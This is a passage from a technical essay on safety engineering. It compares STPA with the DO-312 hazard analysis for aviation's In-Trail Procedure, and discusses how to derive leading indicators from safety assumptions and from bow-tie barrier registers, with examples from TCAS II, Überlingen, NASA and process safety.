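The mismatch comes from the definitions. One of two definitions in DO-312 describes an operational hazard as an event that may arise "when the system is in a faulted mode", so it includes failures that endanger nobody. A reviewer who compared the two lists of hazards directly would report eleven gaps, almost all of them false. A difference between the lists can only show a real gap if their entries are at the same level.

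Some differences remain at the level of commands. *A New Approach to Certifying Safety in NextGen* (Leveson and Wilkinson, 2011), a set of slides from an earlier stage of the project, compares five unsafe actions by the crew. (This is Chris Wilkinson of Honeywell, not the former offshore regulator.) Both analyses include carrying out the manoeuvre when the criteria are not met and failing to complete it. Only the STPA includes carrying it out without approval, before approval or too long after approval. The DO-312 analysts described their hazards with five conditions, such as the controller's decision and the crew's second check, each with three possible values, which gives 243 combinations. Many are harmless, but the NASA report identifies hazardous ones that nobody analysed, including the crew going ahead after the controller has refused.

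### Two items that disappeared

Most airliners on these routes have a collision-avoidance system that can issue an advisory to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The DO-312 analysts recognised that such an advisory could make a crew break off an ITP manoeuvre, which is partly why they listed interruption as a hazard. But the fault tree for that hazard omits the advisory. Its only two basic causes are a technical failure, such as an engine problem, and the crew's misuse of traffic information.

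This omission could affect the risk estimate. DO-312 also has a diagram of what might follow an interruption, which gives the crew an 80% chance of seeing and avoiding a nearby aircraft. Fleming and colleagues point out that this figure does not depend on the reason for the interruption. If the reason was a collision-avoidance advisory, another aircraft is already close.

The STPA includes the collision-avoidance system, but in a different scenario, where the crew does not receive an advisory, or ignores it, and continues when it should break off. The resulting requirement is for crews to act on any alert. A separate constraint is that crews must not break off without need, because doing so may itself bring aircraft too close together. The scenario that DO-312 lost, in which a crew obeys an advisory and abandons the climb halfway, has no entry of its own in the STPA's tables of causes either.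 A reviewer who searched both documents for the system's name could easily conclude, wrongly, that the STPA had filled the gap.

The crew's second check dropped out of the hazard analysis in a similar way. DO-312 requires the crew to reassess the criteria after receiving clearance, and its analysts listed failure to do so as a basic cause. Fleming and colleagues found that this failure then seems to have been overlooked in the analysis of every hazard, including the hazard of carrying out a clearance that does not meet the criteria. The STPA includes a crew's failure to check again as a cause of that unsafe control action. A safety case written from DO-312 might well assume that crews always make the second check, and nobody would have a reason to monitor whether they do.

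Neither case is much evidence of how much STPA can find, because the DO-312 analysts had written both items down and lost them between one step and the next. Anyone who traced the abnormal events into the fault trees could have found them without a second analysis. In STPA, each result refers to the one before it, which is meant to prevent such losses but doesn't always. The 2011 slides list a sixth hazard, that new equipment interferes with other safety-critical systems. The NASA report lists only the other five, although one table heading still refers to the sixth by number and the concern remains as a constraint on the equipment. The report also gives the number of unsafe control actions as 14 in some places and 13 in another.

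### Why messages go wrong

The two methods differ more clearly in how they explain communication errors. Suppose a crew starts the manoeuvre too close to the reference aircraft, and neither the crew nor the controller notices. In the DO-312 fault tree, this can happen because the crew does not understand the minimum distance, or because the controller either does not receive the distance or fails to see that it is too small. The only cause of communication errors in the tree is data corruption during transmission.

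The STPA has more ordinary explanations. People may confuse sources of information, mix up the old and new communication protocols, mistype a number or misspeak. According to the tables of causes, the controller may also send the approval on a channel the crew is not monitoring, or the wrong aircraft may accept it. These scenarios lead to requirements that could prevent the mistakes. For example, once a crew has made a request, the rest of the exchange must stay on the same channel. The protocol must also define when a message is complete.

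DO-312 instead assumes that a controller would approve a distance that is too small, or approve without having received one, no more than "Very Rarely", which it defines as less than 0.01% of the time. Fleming and colleagues object, with good reason, that such numbers are hard to support and don't show how to prevent the error. Still, the assumption has a threshold, so an operator could try to monitor it. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%, the operator would need about 30,000 requests in a row without such an error. The STPA scenarios have no threshold, but they suggest more frequent events to monitor, such as crews and controllers using different channels.

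### Nineteen additional requirements

*Assuring Safety of NextGen Procedures*, a conference paper (Fleming, Leveson and Placke, 2013), reports that STPA added nineteen safety requirements that were in neither DO-312 nor a further set of ITP requirements from the Federal Aviation Administration. The NASA report, *Safety Assessment of Complex, Software-Intensive Systems* (Leveson, Fleming and colleagues, 2012), gives no total and mentions only "some additional safety requirements".

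Their example concerns the reference aircraft, which DO-312 assumes will keep to its flight plan during the manoeuvre. But its crew may have an emergency and need to change speed or course immediately, and there should be a procedure for that. This is a good find because it identifies an unstated dependence on another crew, which an operator can then plan for and monitor. DO-312 does cover part of the problem, though. One of its requirements listed in the 2011 slides is that the crew making the manoeuvre must follow regional contingency procedures if it detects that the reference aircraft has come dangerously close. Counting that as partial coverage would give a total lower than nineteen.

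There are other reasons not to rely on the number. Leveson, who invented STPA, was on the team, and the comparison was meant to demonstrate her method. There is no matching count of what DO-312 contains that the STPA lacks. The appendix with the full STPA describes it as only an example that neither an ITP expert nor anyone outside the research group had reviewed. The STPA had a different accident model and different people, but the team's main source on the procedure was DO-312 itself, and the team did not freeze its list before reading the analysis it was checking.

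The STPA was also partial. It covered only one of the five hazards, loss of separation, because the team judged that ITP could not lead to the other four. Yet one of the STPA's requirements forbids controllers to approve a request that would take an aircraft into dangerous weather, which is hard to distinguish from one of the excluded hazards, entering an unsafe region of the atmosphere. Excluding a hazard on this basis is an assumption and should be listed with the others.

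The existence of a gap is much easier to verify than the total. Anyone can check whether DO-312 has a procedure that covers a reference aircraft in trouble. If it doesn't, the gap exists regardless of who found it. Leveson and Wilkinson add that gaps in the analysis do not mean the procedure itself is unsafe, because many other activities help keep it safe.

### How an STPA goes wrong

For a cross-check, the most damaging mistake is to copy the control structure from the safety argument. The analysts can then follow every later step correctly and still find little, because they are looking at the system as the argument describes it. A reviewer can spot this by comparing the diagram with the argument. If every controller and arrow has a counterpart there, often under the same name, the team probably learned little from anyone else. Arrows labelled with hardware, such as "shared bus", suggest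 that somebody copied an engineering drawing, which will show the cables but not the supervisor who tells an operator to hurry. The remedy is to ask the people running the system who gives them instructions, what they rely on to know its state, and what they do when the instructions conflict with that information.

Analysts may also leave controllers out of the diagram, or include them but not analyse their commands. The ITP diagram includes an air traffic manager, a second controller and the crew of the reference aircraft, but the team analysed the commands of only one controller and the crew making the manoeuvre. There may be good reasons to stop there, such as a limited budget, but the analysis therefore has no table for the reference crew, whose change of course is the paper's main example of something DO-312 missed. A reviewer can take each box in the diagram that sends a command and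 look for its entries in the table of unsafe control actions. If a box has no entries, the analysts either overlooked it or chose to leave it out, in which case they should have recorded the decision.

Vague scenarios can hide gaps in the argument when a reviewer matches them to its claims. Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake in the fourth step is to list single factors, such as "wheel speed sensor failure", instead of scenarios. An argument about brakes will almost certainly include a claim that the wheel speed sensors are reliable, so a reviewer would match the two and move on. But in the wet runway scenario, the sensor correctly reports that the wheel is hardly turning, and the aircraft still does not brake. The argument therefore needs another claim, which the reviewer would miss without the full scenario.

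The ITP tables have some entries of this kind. For example, one listed cause of a late approval is that the controller "delays in giving approval", which only repeats the problem. Fleming and colleagues say they kept the causes general on purpose at this stage, which is reasonable for a demonstration. But the row for component failures or changes over time is empty in all ten tables. Gradual change is a large part of what an operator monitors for, so someone using the tables to check a set of indicators would have to fill in that row first.

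STPA also needs an experienced facilitator. In an evaluation for the Federal Aviation Administration, *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results to Support NextGen*, Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar (2013) concluded that new users need several days of training and expertise built up over months or years of safety analysis. A team without an experienced facilitator tends to fall back on the methods it knows. The signs in its paperwork are hazards with names like "engine failure" and table cells marked "not applicable" with no reason given. Unsafe control actions also lack circumstances, or describe what the controller wrongly believes instead of the actual situation.

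The ITP team had the opposite problem. Few people knew STPA better, but no ITP expert reviewed the work, and some of its requirements still have "TBD" in place of a number. One missing number is how many minutes a controller may take to answer a request. Someone who knows oceanic traffic would have to supply it before an operator could monitor the requirement.

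## Leveson's method for deriving indicators from assumptions

An STPA can show which hazards and controls a safety argument lacks, but an operator also needs to know what to measure. In Leveson's method, the analyst works this out by identifying what must stay true for each control to work and how someone would notice if it stopped being true. This produces a second set of indicators, which a reviewer can compare with the set derived from the safety argument.

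Comparing two sets of indicators can expose weaknesses that comparing hazards with claims misses. Suppose a safety case claims that pilots obey collision warnings, and its only indicator for that claim is the share of pilots who have completed a training course. If the second set includes a check of what pilots do when they receive a warning, the reviewer will see that the first set measures only course completion. This works only if the team derives the second set from the reference analysis, without using the assumptions in the safety case.

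### Origins in military planning

In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) traces the idea to assumption-based planning, which RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. The Army was trying to work out how it might fight 25 to 30 years ahead. Projecting current trends into a single most likely future had seemed reasonable during the Cold War, but not after it.

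Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start with an existing plan and look for the assumptions behind it. They call an assumption important if its being false would force the organisation to change the plan significantly, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. They found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated, in a draft of new Army doctrine. One way to find unstated assumptions is to look at the choices in a plan. An army that favours attack over defence presumably assumes that something about the world makes attack the better choice. A safety team can do the same with a design. For example, a backup pump makes sense only if its designers expected the two pumps to rarely fail together.

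Leveson adapted some of RAND's vocabulary for engineered systems:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leading indicator | A warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or is weakening, and that somebody must act | Safety approvals start to take longer |
| Shaping action | A measure that keeps an assumption true | An interlock that forces two events to happen in the right order |
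| Hedging action | A preparation for the failure of an assumption | An automatic shutdown system |
| Signpost | A foreseeable event or change that triggers a planned response | An aviation authority lets aircraft fly closer together |
| Assumption checking | Looking during operation at whether assumptions still hold, including after changes nobody planned | An audit of whether pilots switch on a warning system before take-off |

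In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar illustrates the two kinds of action with the example of someone who needs an unreliable car for a dinner on Friday. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. The distinction is less clear in Leveson's example of a shaping action, an evacuation plan, which prepares for a failure but does nothing to prevent it.

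"Signpost" can also cause confusion, because RAND uses it for an event or threshold that shows an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable, which is close to what Leveson calls a leading indicator.

### Six kinds of assumption

Leveson sorts safety-critical assumptions by what they are about:

1. **Hazards and their causes.** The analysts found the hazards and the ways they can arise, and no new ones have appeared.
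2. **The effectiveness of controls.** For example, a chemical plant's flare tower can burn off the most gas the plant could release.
3. **Operation and environment.** People will run the system as its designers expected, in the surroundings they expected.
4. **Development.** The engineers' working methods and environment were adequate.
5. **The organisation during operation.** Managers, staff and regulators carry out their safety responsibilities, information reaches the people who need it, and the safety policy is more than a document.
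6. **The risk assessment.** Its judgements of severity and vulnerability still hold.

Leveson treats assumptions about hazards, controls and operation as technical, and those about development, the organisation and the risk assessment as managerial. An argument about a technical system will usually cover much of the technical group, because its claims are about equipment and how people use it. It may also cover development. The driverless car example, for instance, included a separate argument about how engineers built the object detection component. But such an argument tends to treat development as finished. If the company later loses its experienced testers and keeps releasing software, the original evidence about its working methods will no longer apply to the product on the road.

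Assumptions about management are easier to leave out. Leveson's account of the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, shows why they matter. The plant's designers assumed that a refrigeration unit would keep a toxic chemical cool. Staff turned the unit off, most likely to save money, and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. Because of the higher threshold, an indicator based on that alarm would have stayed within its limit. Two years before the leak, an audit had found that many safety devices were inadequate or out of order. It had also noted most of the practices that later led to the accident, but Union Carbide did not make sure anyone corrected them. The plant's safety therefore depended on managers acting on audit findings, an assumption that could easily be missing from an argument about tanks and alarms.

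Coordination is another likely gap. When two people or groups control the same process, each may assume the other is doing a job, or they may give conflicting commands. An argument that takes components one at a time can support a claim about each controller without covering how they share the work. Leveson therefore wants designers to record their assumptions about coordination wherever responsibilities overlap.

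### TCAS II, from hazard to check

Leveson's main technical example is TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system like the one in the ocean-crossing example. It receives transponder signals from nearby aircraft and identifies any that might collide with its own aircraft. A traffic advisory shows the crew where the other aircraft is, and a resolution advisory is an instruction to climb or descend.

Leveson helped certify TCAS II in the early 1990s, before STPA existed. According to Leveson and Thomas, almost all the example assumptions relate to scenarios from an unusually thorough fault tree analysis, and a few come from the system's goals and expected environment. They say STPA would have produced all of these assumptions. The example shows at least that a team can derive indicators this way from more than one kind of hazard analysis.

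One hazard is that TCAS contributes to pilots losing control of their aircraft. The resulting constraint is that TCAS must not disrupt pilots or air traffic controllers during critical phases of flight. In one scenario identified in the analysis, a resolution advisory violates this constraint by distracting the crew during take-off. To prevent this, the designers let pilots switch to a mode that shows traffic advisories but suppresses resolution advisories.

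The switch creates a new danger, because a crew that leaves it in that mode will not be told to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. It is safe only if pilots limit its use to take-off and the final approach to parallel runways, where aircraft are expected to come close together. This assumption about pilots arose when the designers added the switch. Leveson and Thomas suggest that airlines could automatically detect departures from TCAS procedures in the flight data they already collect. For the switch, an analyst could count how often crews suppress resolution advisories in other phases of flight.

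Other assumptions underlie numbers in the requirements. TCAS must protect two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. The designers got these figures by assuming that one commercial aircraft flies at no more than 600 knots and climbs or descends at no more than 5,000 feet per minute, then doubling both. The signpost would be the arrival of a faster type of aircraft, so nobody needs to check these assumptions every month. If one arrives, engineers should revisit every design decision that depends on those limits.

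TCAS must also work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within a radius of 5 nautical miles. The designers assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it over the next 20 years. The assumption therefore covered traffic only until 2010 at the latest, and anyone relying on it after that needed new evidence. Leveson and Thomas give denser traffic and reduced separation between aircraft as possible signposts for TCAS.

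The designers also assumed that all aircraft have working transponders. TCAS does not display an aircraft without one, and gives no advisory to avoid it. Aviation authorities can require transponders, but somebody has to make sure that aircraft carry them and that they work. A TCAS manufacturer could not do this alone, and its own tests would not reveal missing or broken transponders.

### The Überlingen collision

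Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002. In Leveson's account, three parties could influence how a crew responded to another aircraft: TCAS, the air traffic controller, and the airline that trained the crew. At the time there was no practical way to send TCAS advisories to the ground automatically. The designers therefore expected the pilot to obey a resolution advisory at once while the co-pilot told the controller about it by radio. If the controller's instructions conflicted with TCAS, the crew was to follow TCAS.

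The collision exposed several broken assumptions:

- **Staffing.** Two controllers should have been on duty. The Swiss control centre handling the aircraft had not kept to this at night for some time.
- **Training.** The airline should have been training its pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict. It had not done so for a long time, and apparently nobody had the job of making sure that it did, or whoever had the job was not doing it.
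- **Which advisory to obey.** Pilots should have followed TCAS over the controller. Nobody knows whether crews had broken this rule before, because nobody had checked.

Maintenance work had also disabled the audible alarm that warned the controller of conflicts, and he did not know it was off. Leveson points out that the controller could have adjusted his behaviour if he had known.

Duty rosters would have revealed the staffing problem before the collision, and training records would have revealed the other long-standing failure. Flight data could have shown what crews did when they received conflicting instructions. These checks would have taken little effort, but different organisations held the information. The maker of TCAS could have monitored every claim about its equipment without learning how many controllers worked nights in Switzerland. The relevant assumptions are also easier to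 pick out from a long list after a collision than before one.

### What to record for each indicator

Leveson asks for four things with every leading indicator: the assumption behind it, how to check that assumption, when to check it, and what to do if it has failed. An organisation also has to make somebody responsible for the check and the response. She wants people to plan the response in advance because managers who first have to decide whether bad news is real may find reasons to ignore it.

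Her example comes from NASA, which lost the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003 and then set up an Independent Technical Authority to make safety decisions free from cost and schedule pressures. Its responsibilities included approving waivers, which allow a project to depart from a technical requirement. One danger was that approvals would take so long that engineers would start working around the authority. The table shows how the four fields might be filled in for this example and for the TCAS switch. Leveson supplies the Shuttle assumption, measurement and response, and the other entries are illustrations.

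| Field | Shuttle approvals | TCAS switch |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The authority provides an independent assessment of safety decisions | Pilots suppress resolution advisories only during take-off or final approach to parallel runways |
| How to check | Measure how long reviews and approvals take | Search flight data for use of the mode in other phases |
| When to check | Monthly | After every flight |
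| What to do if it fails | Find out why approvals have slowed, then change the organisation or programme to speed them up | Find out why crews use the mode, then change procedures or training |

Leveson calls for a review if approval times increase "significantly", which is too vague for UL 4600 because it requires an indicator to have a threshold. NASA could have set one. For example, if approvals normally took 20 days, it could have started a review when the monthly average reached 30 days.

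Approval time could also mislead. Once engineers stop asking for approval, the authority has fewer requests to handle and may answer the rest faster, so the indicator would improve just as the assumption failed. Counting requests as well would help to reveal this. Leveson and Thomas report that the authority's independence weakened over time, so the assumption was worth monitoring. In their account, an outside audit by the US Government Accountability Office, rather than an indicator, later revealed the decline.

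### Vulnerability or likelihood

Risk assessments usually combine the severity of an event with its probability, and engineers often give little further attention to events that seem improbable. Leveson objects that many accidents come from hazards that somebody identified and then dismissed as improbable. She asks instead whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the life of the system. If so, the assumption stays under consideration, though it doesn't have to get an expensive control.

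Leveson has good reasons to distrust the probabilities. Boeing's 787 entered service with an assumed rate of one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. In a case she investigated, a chemical company had decided in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. The first explosion was enough to disprove the assumption, without any probability estimate. Engineers designing a new plant still treated the catalyst as inert and left it out of their risk assessment, and that plant had a serious accident too.

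The argument for using likelihood is that monitoring takes time and money, so an operator has to decide what to check first. Leveson accepts that nobody can check everything and proposes ranking indicators by the severity of the hazards behind them. But many of the TCAS assumptions could lead to a midair collision if they failed, so severity gives them the same rank. Suppose an analyst has time to check only one of two such assumptions each month, and one will probably fail within a year while the other might fail once in a century. Even a rough estimate of likelihood would give the analyst a reason to check the first.

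RAND's planners did use likelihood to shorten overlong lists of assumptions. Dewar and colleagues advise deleting the assumptions with the lowest risk (roughly, importance multiplied by the probability of failure), but only when necessary and with the agreement of the organisation's leaders. The assumption that the military threat in Europe would continue once seemed so unlikely to fail that it could have been deleted, but the threat later disappeared.

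The two positions are closer than they appear. Leveson concedes that plausibility could reasonably be seen as a stand-in for likelihood. She says she sorts assumptions only into "possible" and "impossible", but she also treats a meteorite hitting an aircraft as too implausible to consider, although it is physically possible. In practice, the positions differ on whether anyone can estimate probabilities well enough to justify deleting an assumption permanently.

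A sensible compromise is to use plausibility to decide what stays on the list and likelihood to decide how often to check it. A bad likelihood estimate will then delay a check instead of removing it. Keeping unlikely but plausible events on the list is especially important in a cross-check, because the people who wrote the argument may have dismissed the same events.

### Complete and minimal

Before the loss of Columbia, the Shuttle programme collected 600 metrics a month. According to Leveson, none of them helped predict the accident or showed that the programme was becoming more dangerous. She blames the habit of gathering large amounts of data in the hope that some of it will be useful, and proposes requirements for a better set of indicators. Two of these requirements seem to conflict, because the set should be complete, covering every critical assumption, but also minimal, with no assumption,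 check or action that is unnecessary for preventing accidents.

A set of indicators could in principle cover all the critical assumptions and nothing else, but nobody can prove that a list of assumptions is complete, as Dewar and colleagues admit about their own method. An analyst who removes a check because it looks unnecessary may be removing the only warning of a problem that nobody yet understands, while keeping every doubtful check pushes the total back towards 600 metrics.

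The two requirements are manageable if the written list of assumptions is complete and staff carry out as few checks as possible. An interlock may enforce one assumption so reliably that staff need only test the interlock. Another assumption may fail only after a particular change, so a signpost is enough. When a process enforces several safety constraints, Leveson suggests occasionally checking that people follow it instead of continually checking each assumption.

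Leveson and her colleagues tried an early version of the method on NASA's technical authority and identified 250 potential risks. NASA would not have had to assess most of them continually, because shaping and hedging actions could deal with them. Leveson compares this number favourably with the 600 Shuttle metrics, but the comparison is generous to her method because the 250 risks came from an analysis of one management structure and the 600 metrics from the whole Shuttle programme.

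### Where people have tried it

*Developing System-Based Leading Indicators for Proactive Risk Management* (Khawaji, 2012), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, applied similar ideas to a separation unit in a chemical plant. The hazard was a release of hydrocarbons, and the constraint was to keep the pressure within the vessel's design limits. Khawaji looked at how an operator might fail to do this because of poor information, a wrong understanding of the process or an inadequate response. For example, an operator who has seen several harmless pressure rises may stop reacting to them, so one indicator counts the rises that no one acted on.

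Khawaji's worked example produced 11 indicators for the unit and five for the facility, such as the number of overdue safety-critical inspections. The 11 unit indicators covered only one of seven physical constraints on the vessel. If each of the other six also needed 11, the vessel would have 77 indicators, plus the five for the facility. Khawaji expects long lists and includes a step for screening indicators by their sensitivity and by the size and timing of their effects. But the example ends before that step, and most of its indicators have no thresholds.

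EWaSAP (Early Warning Sign Analysis using STPA) adds steps to STPA for deciding what data would reveal a broken assumption and what sensors could detect it. It also adds "awareness actions", in which a controller who notices a warning sign alerts others. *Supporting the Concept of Early Warning Analysis* (2014), by EWaSAP's lead developer, Dokas, reports on a project to develop early warnings of safety problems in drinking water plants.

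Leveson describes a trial of EWaSAP at one such plant, the closest of these applications to a comparison of two indicator sets. The analysis produced 43 warning signs. The plant already used six of them, and the other 37 were new. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. This is good evidence that the method can suggest measurements that experienced staff find useful. It is weaker evidence that the plant's existing set was badly incomplete, because most of the 43 signs were not added. Leveson gives no count of existing indicators that EWaSAP did not produce, and notes that the method concentrates on physical signs, so it would not fill the gaps in management and culture.

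*Monitoring safety during airline operations* (Scarinci, 2017) notes that an airline can monitor more than 1,000 parameters per flight but has limited resources to analyse them, and uses STPA to guide the monitoring. *Active STPA* (2019), an MIT dissertation, describes a way to compare flight data and voluntary reports with an existing STPA. When the data or reports conflict with the analysis, analysts reconsider their assumptions about human behaviour and the environment. This could reveal an assumption that nobody had written down, but only if something unusual shows up in the data first.

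*Introducing STAMP-Based Leading Indicators of Organizational Safety Risk to an Airline* (Braganza and Hirsch, 2025) describes introducing the method to managers at Sunwing. It recommends starting with a basic prototype, keeping the control structure and indicators simple, and translating the "systems" jargon. This makes the method easier to adopt, but a simplified control structure may leave out people whose roles the safety argument also omits, such as a contractor or night supervisor.

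There is little evidence that such indicators warn of accidents. Khawaji argues that leading indicators could have prevented the 2005 accident at BP's Texas City refinery, where staff had investigated only two of eight serious incidents involving the same equipment. But Khawaji made this judgement in hindsight and leaves further validation of the method to future research. Leveson also calls her experience with TCAS anecdotal and says more careful evaluations are necessary.

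The closest thing to a successful prediction comes from business planning. In late 2000, Dewar and his colleagues told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. The head of planning agreed that the company should consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. The method had identified a vulnerable assumption in advance, but not when it would fail.

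Dewar acknowledges that the surprises a method has prevented are difficult to count. He also explains in his 1993 report that following a single plan over time cannot prove that the method works, because there is no competing plan to compare it with. An operator could make a similar comparison by running the argument-derived and assumption-based indicators side by side for several years and recording which set first detected each serious problem.

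## Using a bow-tie barrier register as the reference

STPA and Leveson's indicators usually require a new analysis. Companies that run refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms often already have bow ties and a register that lists each barrier and its condition. A reviewer can use that register as the reference, provided the safety case was not based on it. The comparison will mostly reveal missing controls, because people draw bow ties to manage accidents they already know about.

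The first known mention of bow ties is in 1979 course notes from the British chemical company ICI, according to *Driving quality and consistency in barrier management* (Boult, Rowe and McCulloch, 2020). Shell adopted bow ties in the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire, and they became especially popular in offshore safety cases. The main guidance is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, produced with the Energy Institute in London.

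### The parts of a bow tie

The table defines each part and illustrates it with a petrol tank.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An operation, activity or material that could cause harm | Petrol in a storage tank |
| Top event | The moment when people lose control of the hazard | The tank overflows |
| Threat | A direct cause of the top event | A delivery is larger than the space left in the tank |
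| Consequence | Harm that could follow the top event | Burns from a petrol fire |
| Preventive barrier | Stops a threat from causing the top event | A trip that shuts the inlet valve when the level gets too high |
| Mitigating barrier | Stops the top event from causing harm, or reduces the harm | A firewater system |
| Degradation factor | Something that weakens a barrier | A technician leaves the trip disabled after a test |
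| Degradation control | Keeps a degradation factor from weakening the barrier | A second technician checks that the trip is working again |

"Hazard" has a different meaning in a bow tie than in STPA. Petrol in a sound tank is already a hazard in a bow tie, whereas in STPA the hazard would be a dangerous state, such as petrol escaping. The bow tie's top event is therefore usually the closest match for an STPA hazard.

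Several threats can lead to the same top event, and several consequences can follow it. Each threat should be enough to cause the top event if no barrier stops it. The worst consequence happens only if every barrier on the path from the threat fails or is too weak.

### What counts as a barrier

CCPS and the Energy Institute require a barrier to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective preventive barrier can stop the threat completely, and an effective mitigating barrier can stop the consequence or make it less severe. An independent barrier does not depend on the threat or on another barrier on the same line, and an auditable barrier can be checked.

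A barrier that has to act must be able to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. A shutdown valve is therefore only part of a barrier. In the tank example, the whole barrier is the level sensor, the logic that compares its reading with a limit, and the valve.

Several people who worked on the book also wrote a conference paper with the same title. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018) shows a drilling contractor's bow tie, drawn without such rules, with 20 preventive and 32 mitigating barriers. Managers who see that many may believe an accident is impossible. Under the rules, a threat line typically has between one and five barriers.

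Many of the surplus entries are activities such as training, audits and maintenance programmes. These help other barriers work but cannot by themselves stop an event such as a tank overflowing. The guidance treats them as degradation controls where they are particularly relevant to one barrier, and otherwise leaves them in the company's safety management system to avoid cluttering the diagram. A reviewer who finds nothing about training in a good bow tie should therefore check the management system before concluding that the company has overlooked it.

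Another common error is to list a barrier's failure, such as "high-level alarm fails", as a threat. Like a vague STPA scenario, such an entry can falsely match a claim about reliability, and nobody then asks why the level was rising.

### From diagram to register

The bow-tie diagram shows which barriers exist, and the register gives each barrier a row with the information staff need to look after it. *Use of Live Barrier Models to Manage Risk* (Joseph, 2021) describes such a system at Atlantic LNG, a natural gas company in Trinidad and Tobago. In the table below, the firewater pump's required performance comes from that paper, and the rest is illustrative.

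| Barrier | Function | Owner | Required performance | Test | Current condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level trip | Stop the flow before the tank overflows | Instrument engineer | Shut the inlet valve within 20 seconds of the tank reaching 95% full | Simulate a high level every six months | Partially effective, test overdue |
| Firewater pump | Supply water to fight a fire | Maintenance manager | Reach design flow and pressure within 30 seconds and run for at least two hours | Timed start and full run | Effective |

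The register should also list each barrier's degradation factors and controls, either in further columns or on a linked sheet.

Atlantic LNG rates barriers as effective, partially effective or impaired. A barrier with overdue inspection or maintenance is rated partially effective if there is adequate mitigation, such as backup equipment. The company also has someone verify that the test procedure tests the required function and that the records show acceptable results.

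Johnson and colleagues suggest colours for a barrier's condition, including white for "no data", which is useful because staff may otherwise leave a barrier green when nobody knows its condition. They also warn that a "real time" display may show information entered months or years ago, so a reviewer should check the date of the last test as well as the colour.

A barrier register can leave out barriers that appear in the bow ties. Atlantic LNG's register covers only hardware, although its bow ties can also include human actions. If a reviewer used only the hardware register, the reference would omit an operator's duty to stop a delivery. The reviewer should take the barriers from the bow-tie diagrams and use the register for details about them.

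Templates can also affect what a register contains. SBM Offshore, which operates floating oil production vessels, draws up standard bow ties for the whole company. Staff from each vessel then keep the barriers they have and delete the rest. Boult and colleagues report that this produced 23 bow ties in five days, compared with 10 to 15 before. But a threat missing from the template could be missing from every vessel's bow ties, so the workshops also cover what else the vessel has or needs. The deletions are worth recording because they show a reviewer which barriers other vessels have and this one lacks.

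### Drawing indicators from the register

An operator can find several things to measure in each row. For the high-level trip, they could track whether staff test it on time, how often it passes, how often the level gets high enough to activate it, and how often it then fails. The required performance sets the pass mark for each test, but managers still have to decide how many late or failed tests to accept.

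*Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006), guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends choosing indicators in pairs, an approach HSE calls "dual assurance". It starts with what could go wrong and lists the "risk control systems" meant to prevent it or limit the harm, such as inspection and maintenance. Each important system gets a lagging indicator, which shows whether it achieved its purpose, and at least one leading indicator, which shows whether staff are carrying out its critical parts. Senior managers set the tolerance for each leading indicator, so that the person responsible for an activity does not also decide how much slippage is acceptable.

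Leading and lagging indicators are more informative together than separately. If the leading indicators look good but the lagging one is poor, the control system probably does not work, even though staff are running it as planned. If the leading indicators are poor but nothing is going wrong, they may measure something too far removed from the control that matters.

HSE's worked example is a chemical storage site with 160 tanks. For inspection and maintenance, the lagging indicator counts unexpected leaks caused by equipment failure. The two leading indicators are the share of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected or tested, and the share of maintenance actions completed on time. HSE rejects a count of fires started by faulty electrical equipment because such fires should be too rare for the count to be useful. A shortlist of indicators chosen this way suits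 a monthly report to managers but is a poor reference for a cross-check, so the reviewer should compare the argument with every barrier in the register, including those without an indicator.

The American scheme came out of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that BP and the industry typically relied on measures of personal safety, such as slips, trips and falls, according to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022). The board asked for a standard on process safety indicators, which the American Petroleum Institute (API) first published in 2010. The third edition is *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), usually called RP 754.

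API (2012) explained RP 754's four tiers to the Safety Board. The cost thresholds in the table come from CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), and the examples are illustrative.

| Tier | What it covers | Example for the petrol tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | An overflow leads to a fire that costs the company at least $100,000 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | The fire costs at least $2,500 but less than $100,000 |
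| 3 | Challenges to barriers that stop short of Tiers 1 and 2 | The level reaches the limit and the trip shuts the valve |
| 4 | The performance of management systems | Staff carry out 95% of trip tests on time |

Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly under standard definitions and choose their own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4. Most indicators from a barrier register belong in Tiers 3 and 4, though CCPS says there is no definite line between them. Tiers 1 and 2 cover any release that meets the definition, whether or not anyone foresaw its cause. They can therefore reveal a threat missing from both the register and the argument, but only after a release.

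HSE's method can be circular when a reviewer uses it for a cross-check. At Britain's most hazardous chemical sites, HSE refers the team to the risk control systems in the safety report, which makes the site's case to the regulator, and recommends a team familiar with that report. This is an efficient way to choose indicators, but the resulting set is close to one derived from the safety case's argument. Many British sites have also put their bow ties in the safety report, so a reviewer could easily end up comparing three versions of the same list.

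### Comparing the register with the argument

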